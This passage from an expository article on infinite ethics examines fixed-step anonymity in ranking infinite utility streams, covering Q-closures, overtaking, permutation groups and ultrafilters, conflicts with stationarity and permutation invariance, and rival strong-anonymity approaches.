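The tails now match, so the comparison depends on the heads, (0, 3) for u and (1, 1) for v. Q-utilitarianism ranks u above v, because u's head sums to 3 and v's to 2. Q-leximin ranks v above u, because the worst-off generation in the head has 1 in v and 0 in u.

Q-generalised Lorenz does not rank u and v, since v has the higher minimum and u has the higher total. No other permutation in Q can change this. Hammond Equity implies Pigou-Dalton Equity, so Q-leximin agrees with every ranking that Q-generalised Lorenz makes. Q-leximin ranks v strictly higher, so Q-generalised Lorenz cannot rank u at least as good as v. It also cannot rank v at least as good as u. If it did, some rearrangement of v would have at least as large a total in the head and a tail at least as high, which is impossible because Q-utilitarianism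 ranks u above v.

### Adding overtaking

A Q-closure still requires one tail to be at least as high as the other after the rearrangement. Kamaga and Kojima's 2010 paper on overtaking drops this requirement and adds fixed-step anonymity to overtaking versions of utilitarianism and leximin. Utilitarian overtaking ranks x above y if x's running total is larger than y's at every date from some point on, and ranks them as equally good if the totals are equal at every date from some point on. Leximin overtaking does the same using leximin comparisons of the heads. Both satisfy weak consistency, which requires a lead to hold at every late date. Because of this requirement, weak consistency is compatible with fixed-step anonymity and Pareto, unlike strong consistency.

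One of their examples compares x = (1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, ...) with y = (1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/9, 2/9, 2/27, ...). The running totals are equal at every odd date and x's is higher at every even date, so overtaking does not rank them. Fixed-step Q-utilitarianism doesn't either, because no fixed-step rearrangement makes one tail at least as high as the other. But swapping the two terms in each successive pair of y gives (2/3, 1, 2/9, 2/3, ...), whose running total is below that of x at every date. The combined relation therefore ranks x above y.

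This example also shows that overtaking violates permutation invariance. Swapping neighbours in both streams leaves x unchanged but turns an unranked pair into a ranked one. The proof of transitivity for Q-closures no longer works, and Kamaga and Kojima restore transitivity by allowing a separate permutation for each stream.

They compare this method with Lauwers's, which uses only the heads whose length is a multiple of some k. For leximin, the two methods produce the same relation. For u and v, leximin favours v at every even date and u at every odd date, so leximin overtaking cannot rank them. With k = 2, only the even dates count, so v is better.

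For totals, the two methods agree on strict rankings but not on ties. Lauwers's method ranks b and (1/2, 1/2, ...) as equally good, while the permutation method leaves them unranked. Heads with equal totals can contain different values, but leximin treats two heads as equal only if one is a rearrangement of the other.

In 2010, Geir Asheim and Kuntal Banerjee simplified this part of the theory by deriving fixed-step versions of overtaking and catching-up from weaker axioms. Their framework covers both utilitarianism and leximin because it does not specify how to compare the finite heads.

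Kamaga and Kojima changed their notation between versions of the overtaking paper. *Q-Anonymity and preference continuity* (2007), the first version, uses "Q-anonymity" to mean fixed-step anonymity. By January 2009 they were writing S for the set of fixed-step permutations and reserving Q for an arbitrary group, so the later "S-anonymity" is the same condition as the earlier "Q-anonymity".

### Groups larger than the fixed-step group

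The theorems on Q-closures hold for any group of cyclic permutations that contains the finite ones, and a larger group ranks more pairs. Lauwers answered Basu and Mitra's open question by showing that some larger groups of this kind contain the fixed-step group, and Demichelis and colleagues confirmed the result by describing some of them explicitly. In one of these groups, each permutation has a number k and rearranges utilities only within blocks ending at k², (2k)², (3k)², and so on. With k = 1, the blocks end at 1, 4, 9, 16, ... and have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, ..., so there is no limit on how far a utility can move.

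Every fixed-step permutation belongs to this group, because a permutation with step k has a block end at every multiple of k, and (kn)² is always such a multiple. As with the fixed-step permutations, these form a group because two of them with numbers k and m share the block ends (kmn)². The group also allows new comparisons. Suppose one stream has 1s at positions 2, 5, 10, 17, ... and 0s elsewhere, and another has 1s at 4, 9, 16, 25, ... and 0s elsewhere. Fixed-step anonymity and Pareto do not rank them, but the larger group contains the permutation that exchanges 2 with 4, 5 with 9, 10 with 16, and so on, so the two streams are equally good.

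Placing the block ends at (kn)⁴ gives an even larger group, and placing them at (kn)⁸ gives a still larger one, so none of these groups is the largest. Adachi and colleagues describe another way to build explicit groups, which is to combine two groups if applying finitely many permutations from them in succession never produces an infinite cycle. They use this to extend the fixed-step group with permutations whose blocks end at 2ᵐ, 3ᵐ, 4ᵐ, ... for some m.

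### Why nobody can describe a largest group

A group of cyclic permutations is maximal if adding any other permutation would create an infinite cycle. There is more than one maximal group, because none can contain both the permutation that swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, and the one that swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on.

The two swaps combine into an infinite cycle because they have no cut dates in common. A date t is a cut date of a permutation if the permutation rearranges the first t positions only among themselves. The first swap has cut dates 2, 4, 6, ... and the second has 1, 3, 5, .... If two permutations have infinitely many cut dates in common, their combination has those cut dates too, so all of its cycles are finite.

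We can therefore define a group by choosing a family of infinite sets of dates and admitting every permutation whose cut dates include one of those sets. The overlap of any two sets in the family must contain a set in the family. The fixed-step group uses the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. If we used every infinite set of dates, transitivity would bring back strong anonymity, because Lauwers shows that any permutation can be produced by applying two permutations in succession, each with infinitely many cut dates.

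For the group to be a largest one, we must make this choice for every set of dates, accepting either the set or its complement into the family, and any two accepted sets must still have infinitely many dates in common. We must accept the even dates or the odd dates, the multiples of 4 or the rest, and so on for every other set, including those that follow no pattern. Once we add every set that contains an accepted one, the family is an ultrafilter of the kind that gave a complete order by determining which horizons are "decisive". The axiom of choice guarantees that such families exist, but nobody can give a rule that specifies one.

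Some cyclic permutations have no cut dates. Demichelis and colleagues give an example that exchanges positions 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 7, 6 and 9, and so on. Lauwers's general theorem covers these too, using divisions of the positions into finite pieces instead of sets of dates. It applies to groups that contain, along with each permutation, every other rearrangement within its cycles. Such a group is a largest one exactly when the corresponding family of divisions is an ultrafilter. Anonymity must be this strong if anonymity and Pareto alone are to rank every pair of streams of 0s and 1s. This fits the result by Zame and Lauwers that no complete order of this kind has an explicit description.

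### A pair that stays unranked

Lauwers gives a pair of streams that fixed-step anonymity and Pareto do not rank. Let s have 1s at positions 1, 6, 15, 28, ..., let t have 1s at positions 3, 10, 21, 36, ..., and let both have 0s elsewhere. The 1s fall on the triangular numbers, alternating between s and t, and the gaps between them keep growing.

For any step k, the gaps eventually exceed k, and from then on no block of length k contains more than one of these positions. Infinitely many blocks have a 1 in s and none in t, and the reverse is true of infinitely many others. Rearranging utilities within a block cannot change its number of 1s, so no such rearrangement can make either stream at least as high as the other everywhere.

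The fixed-step catching-up rule, which compares totals at multiples of k, does rank the pair:

| Dates | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–9 | 10–14 | 15–20 | 21–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total of t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Stream s is never behind t, so it is at least as good as t. The stretches in which s leads keep getting longer, so for every k some multiple of k falls within one of them. Therefore t is not at least as good as s, and the rule ranks s above t. Kamaga and Kojima's fixed-step overtaking rule leaves the two streams unranked, because for every k their totals are equal at some multiples of k and s is ahead at others.

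The table shows the totals for a and b when each date is stretched into a longer period than the one before. Ordinary catching-up ranked a above b because each 1 in a came one period before the matching 1 in b. Fixed-step catching-up corrects this when the delay is always one period, but it still favours the earlier stream when the delays grow without limit.

Impartiality does not settle whether s should rank above t. Exchanging positions 1 and 3, 6 and 10, 15 and 21, and so on turns s into t, so a group containing this permutation makes them equally good. Exchanging 3 and 6, 10 and 15, 21 and 28, and so on turns t into s without its first 1, so a group containing that permutation makes s better than t. We can add either permutation to the fixed-step group without creating an infinite cycle, but not both. The first has cut dates 3–5, 10–14, 21–27, ... and the second has all the others. An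 ultrafilter contains exactly one of these two sets, and equal treatment gives no reason to prefer either.

Kamaga and Kojima acknowledge that fixed-step anonymity is not the strongest condition compatible with strong Pareto, and their four theorems would also apply to a largest group. They still favour the closures based on fixed-step permutations for practical purposes, because these have explicit descriptions.

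## Costs found since 2007 and the bearing on infinite ethics

The blocks of a fixed-step permutation start at position 1, so the reorderings that fixed-step anonymity allows depend on where the numbering starts and what order it follows. Dependence on the starting point conflicts with stationarity, and dependence on the order conflicts with permutation invariance.

### Adding a generation at the start

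In *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, Asheim and colleagues showed that no relation can combine stationarity with fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto, because adding the same first generation to both streams can change their ranking. Fixed-step anonymity makes a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) equally good. Now let both streams begin with an extra generation at utility 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
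|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 followed by a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same stream after swapping neighbours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 followed by b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fixed-step anonymity makes the top two rows equally good. Strong Pareto makes the middle row better than the bottom row, because they differ only at position 1, where the middle row has a 1 and the bottom row has a 0. So the top row (0 followed by a) is better than the bottom row (0 followed by b), although a and b are equally good on their own.

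The conflict can make a society reverse its plans. Suppose this year's utility is 0 whatever we do, and from next year on we can have either a or b′ = (0.5, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Counting from this year, 0 followed by a is as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and 0 followed by b′ is as good as (0.5, 0, 1, 0, ...), so we choose a. Counting from next year, b′ is better than b by strong Pareto, and b is as good as a, so we then prefer b′, even though we have learned nothing new.

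*How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) uses the known result that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Time invariance means applying the same rule at every date. Time consistency means that the ranking of two plans with the same first period stays the same once that period has passed. A ranking that is not stationary must therefore lack time invariance or time consistency. Supporters of fixed-step anonymity could keep time consistency by permanently tying the blocks to one starting year, but then later generations would need to know when the count began. Or they could restart the count each year and accept that the ranking of two plans may reverse over time. Asheim and colleagues don't regard such reversals as irrational, because a planner who foresees them can choose the best plan that later planners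 will follow. They also note that other equitable rules lack stationarity, including maximin, which judges a stream by its worst-off generation.

Stationarity has its own drawback, which is that a stationary relation satisfying strong Pareto can't treat a and b as equals. Asheim and colleagues cite a result by Dutta (2008) that if such a relation ranks the two at all, it must prefer a, the stream whose good periods come earlier. Suppose b were at least as good as a. By stationarity, 0 followed by b would be at least as good as 0 followed by a, which is b itself. But by strong Pareto, a is better than 0 followed by b, because it has an extra 1 at position 1 and is otherwise the same. So a would be better than b, which contradicts the assumption.

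The same paper's main theorem on equal treatment concerns numerical functions that never fall when utilities rise, that fall when the first generation's utility is lowered in an otherwise constant stream, and that satisfy a weak form of continuity. If utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, no such function satisfies both stationarity and finite anonymity. The theorem does not cover incomplete relations, and Basu and Mitra's utilitarian relation, which is incomplete, satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and stationarity. An incomplete relation can combine stationarity with finite anonymity, but not with the fixed-step extension.

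### How much extended anonymity survives

Demichelis and colleagues asked whether any extension of finite anonymity is compatible with stationarity. If a stationary relation is indifferent to a permutation, it must also be indifferent to the same permutation moved one place later. So a relation that is indifferent to swapping 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on must also be indifferent to swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, and together these contradict strong Pareto. Demichelis and colleagues show that either half of stationarity, the half about adding a first generation or the half about removing one, is enough to rule out the fixed-step group. The larger groups with block ends at (kn)², (kn)⁴ and so on fail too.

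A smaller extension still works. It admits a permutation if the share of cut dates among the first n dates approaches 1 as n grows, where a cut date is one across which the permutation moves nothing. For example, the permutation that swaps 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 9 and 10, 16 and 17, and so on qualifies because only the square numbers are not cut dates. Shifting this permutation one place later swaps 2 and 3, 5 and 6, 10 and 11, and so on. Combining the two creates no infinite cycle because it only rearranges positions within the groups 1–3, 4–6, 9–11, and so on.

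This group allows some comparisons that fixed-step anonymity and Pareto do not. For example, it makes a stream with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9, 16, and so on equal to one with 1s at positions 2, 5, 10, 17, and so on. Fixed-step anonymity can't do this, because for every step k some of the squares fall at the end of a block.

But the surviving group can't exchange a and b. If t − 1 and t are both cut dates, every permutation in the group leaves generation t unmoved. Demichelis and colleagues conclude that each permutation leaves infinitely many generations unmoved. It leaves nearly all of them unmoved, since nearly every date is a cut date that immediately follows another. They conjecture that if a stationary Paretian relation is indifferent to a permutation, that permutation must leave infinitely many generations unmoved.

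### Renumbering both streams

Permutation invariance concerns a renumbering of both streams at once, in which each generation keeps the utility it had under each policy and only its number changes. Fixed-step anonymity guarantees this for fixed-step permutations, because each stream remains as good as it was before. But other permutations can change the ranking. The permutation that brings strong anonymity into conflict with Pareto has the following effect on a and b:

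| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a after renumbering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b after renumbering | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping positions 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on in the first row gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is the second row without its first two 1s. The renumbered b is therefore better than the renumbered a. The inverse permutation turns a into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b into (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so the renumbered a is better. In their paper on time-invariant overtaking, Asheim and colleagues used a similar example in which the first entry of a is raised to 1.5, making a strictly better than b. After the renumbering in the table, overtaking ranks the renumbered a strictly below the renumbered b, even with fixed-step anonymity added.

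Their alternative, time-invariant overtaking, does not use the order of the generations. In its utilitarian version, x is at least as good as y if there is a finite set of generations such that x's total is at least as large as y's over that set and every finite set containing it. They prove that the rule satisfies stationarity and permutation invariance.

The rule can rank some streams that differ in every generation. Take u = (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) and v = (−1, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...). Basu and Mitra's relation doesn't rank them, because v is higher in every generation from the second on. But u is ahead by 2 in the first generation, and its later losses add up to only 1. So u has the larger total over any finite set of generations that includes the first, and the rule ranks it as better.

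Time-invariant overtaking leaves a and b unranked. For any finite set of generations, adding enough odd-numbered ones puts a ahead, and adding enough even-numbered ones puts b ahead.

No other rule that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance could rank them either. Goodman and Lederman give a general proof, which here needs only the two pair-swapping permutations. Swapping 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in both streams turns a into b and b into a. If one were better, permutation invariance would make the other better too, so neither is better. Suppose instead that they are equally good, and let a⁻ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) be a without its first 1. By strong Pareto, a is better than a⁻, so b is too. But swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on turns b into a⁻ and a⁻ into b, so a⁻ would also have to be better than b, which is impossible. Therefore a and b must be unranked.

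The same argument applies to pairs that look much easier to compare. In a version of Lauwers's example, one policy gives utility 1 to 99 of every 100 generations, and the other gives it only to the remaining generation. Some permutation exchanges the two streams, so permutation invariance and strong Pareto leave them unranked. Fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto rank the first policy higher, because rearranging its stream within each block of 100 can make it dominate the other.

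### Whether people have a natural order

These examples count against fixed-step anonymity only if the renumberings are legitimate. Generations follow one another in time, and that order gives "99 of every 100" a meaning. An infinite population without an order has no such share, because we can list the same people so that those with utility 1 make up almost any proportion we like. Using the order need not favour earlier generations, since fixed-step anonymity treats a and b equally even though the good periods come first in a. Asheim and Banerjee, who helped develop the order-free rule, also built on fixed-step anonymity in *Fixed-step anonymous overtaking and catching-up* (2010).

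On the other side, Asheim and colleagues argue that if a ranking treats generations equally, the order in which we count them should not matter. Goodman and Lederman make a similar point about Ramsey, who defended impartiality on the grounds that a person's position in time is irrelevant. The argument is strong against a preference for early dates but weaker against using time to measure how often good periods occur, since that gives no date an advantage. Anyone who also rejects that use of time must accept that the two policies in the last example are unranked or equally good.

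The order is harder to defend when the streams list individual people. If every generation has three members, rearranging people within generations is a permutation with step 3, so fixed-step anonymity covers it. But suppose the generations have 1, 3, 5, 7, ... members. One policy gives utility 1 to the first-listed member of each generation from the second on, and another gives it to the last-listed member. The 1s are at positions 2, 5, 10, 17, ... under the first policy and at 4, 9, 16, 25, ... under the second. Fixed-step anonymity and Pareto do not rank these streams, although they differ only in how we listed the members of each generation. We can avoid the problem by adding up each generation's utility first, but not if a generation contains infinitely many people.

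People spread over space raise the same difficulty. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, one participant imagined an endless line of people stretching to the speaker's left and right. If the speaker turns round, infinitely many people change places in the list, which seems morally harmless. Another participant replied that turning round only renumbers the people, so it supports applying a permutation to both streams rather than to one.

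Even on that reading, the example is a problem for fixed-step anonymity. Suppose we list the speaker first, then the nearest person on the right, the nearest on the left, the next on the right, and so on. In one outcome, the speaker and everyone on the left have utility 1 and everyone on the right has 0. In the other, everyone on the right has 1 and the rest have 0. The two count as equally good. After the speaker turns round, the same outcomes give (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and the first counts as better. The ranking therefore depends on which way the speaker is facing, and a moral ranking should not.

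Our choices also affect who will exist, so the seventh entry in one policy's stream and the seventh in another's may belong to different people. In that case we have no reason to apply the same permutation to both streams. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, take this as a case for strong anonymity, since positions in a stream do not stand for particular people. The changing population also weakens the case for strong Pareto. "Nobody is worse off" is a compelling reason when we compare the same people under two policies, but less so when we compare whoever has the same position.

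### Rival responses

Pivato and Fleurbaey divide the positive results into several families, including core relations (with which any acceptable ranking must be compatible), overtaking, averaging, and criteria that focus on the worst-off. Fixed-step anonymity is a condition that we can add to several of these families, not a separate family. Kamaga and Kojima's Q-closures are closest to the core relations, and fixed-step catching-up is a form of overtaking.

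Recent work has more often used other conditions. In October 2026 Dubey and Laguzzi named finite and strong anonymity as the two main forms of the concept, and Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber adopted the strong form again in a follow-up published in 2025. The main alternatives give different answers for three pairs of streams:

| Conditions | a against b | 1s for 99 in every 100, against 1s for the remaining one | b with its first 0 raised to 1, against b |
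|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step anonymity and strong Pareto | Equally good | First is better | First is better |
| Permutation invariance and strong Pareto | Unranked | Unranked | First is better |
| Strong anonymity and a weaker Pareto condition | Equally good | Equally good | Equally good |

Goodman and Lederman accept the unranked pairs and show that, in simple cases, nobody can reduce their number. For streams of 0s and 1s, they define a counting rule under which x is at least as good as y if only finitely many people do better in y, and at least as many do better in x. If a relation satisfies permutation invariance and strong Pareto, every ranking it makes also holds under this rule. They extend the result to streams that each contain finitely many utility levels, using sums of differences instead of counts. The extension also requires that averaging both streams with the same third stream,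 in the same proportions, preserves their ranking. This requirement excludes rules such as leximin that give priority to the worse-off.

The result fails when there are infinitely many utility levels. Suppose that in one outcome infinitely many people have utility 1 and everyone else has 0. In a second outcome, infinitely many different people have utilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, and everyone else has 0. The rule based on sums does not rank these outcomes, but Goodman and Lederman construct a relation that satisfies all their conditions and ranks the first higher.

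Under strong anonymity, a ranking doesn't depend at all on how people are numbered, but many improvements no longer make a stream rank higher. In *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, Asheim and colleagues combine strong anonymity with four other conditions and find that a ranking can respond to one person's well-being only if all but finitely many people are better off than that person by more than some fixed amount. Raising the first entry of (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) can therefore be an improvement, but raising the first entry of b to 1 can't. The same conditions imply that adding people never has positive value, which many utilitarians would reject. Strongly anonymous rules can still guide policy. In *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022) apply a utilitarian rule of this kind to the Ramsey model, a standard model of how much an economy should save,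 and the rule leads to an efficient and sustainable stream.

Dubey and Laguzzi's function assigns each stream a number that stays the same under any permutation of its generations, and it satisfies stationarity. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards, the stream with fewer generations at utility 0 is better. If both streams have the same finite number of these, the one with fewer generations at utility 1 is better, and so on. If both have infinitely many generations at the level reached, they are equally good. The theorem in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* does not rule this function out, because it assumes utilities can take any value between 0 and 1.

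The function satisfies almost weak Pareto, under which a stream is better if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. This is much weaker than strong Pareto. Both (0, 5, 0, 5, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) contain infinitely many 0s, so the function gives them the same number, even though every second generation is better off by 5 in the first stream and none is worse off. Strong Pareto ranks the first stream higher, whether it is combined with fixed-step anonymity or with permutation invariance.
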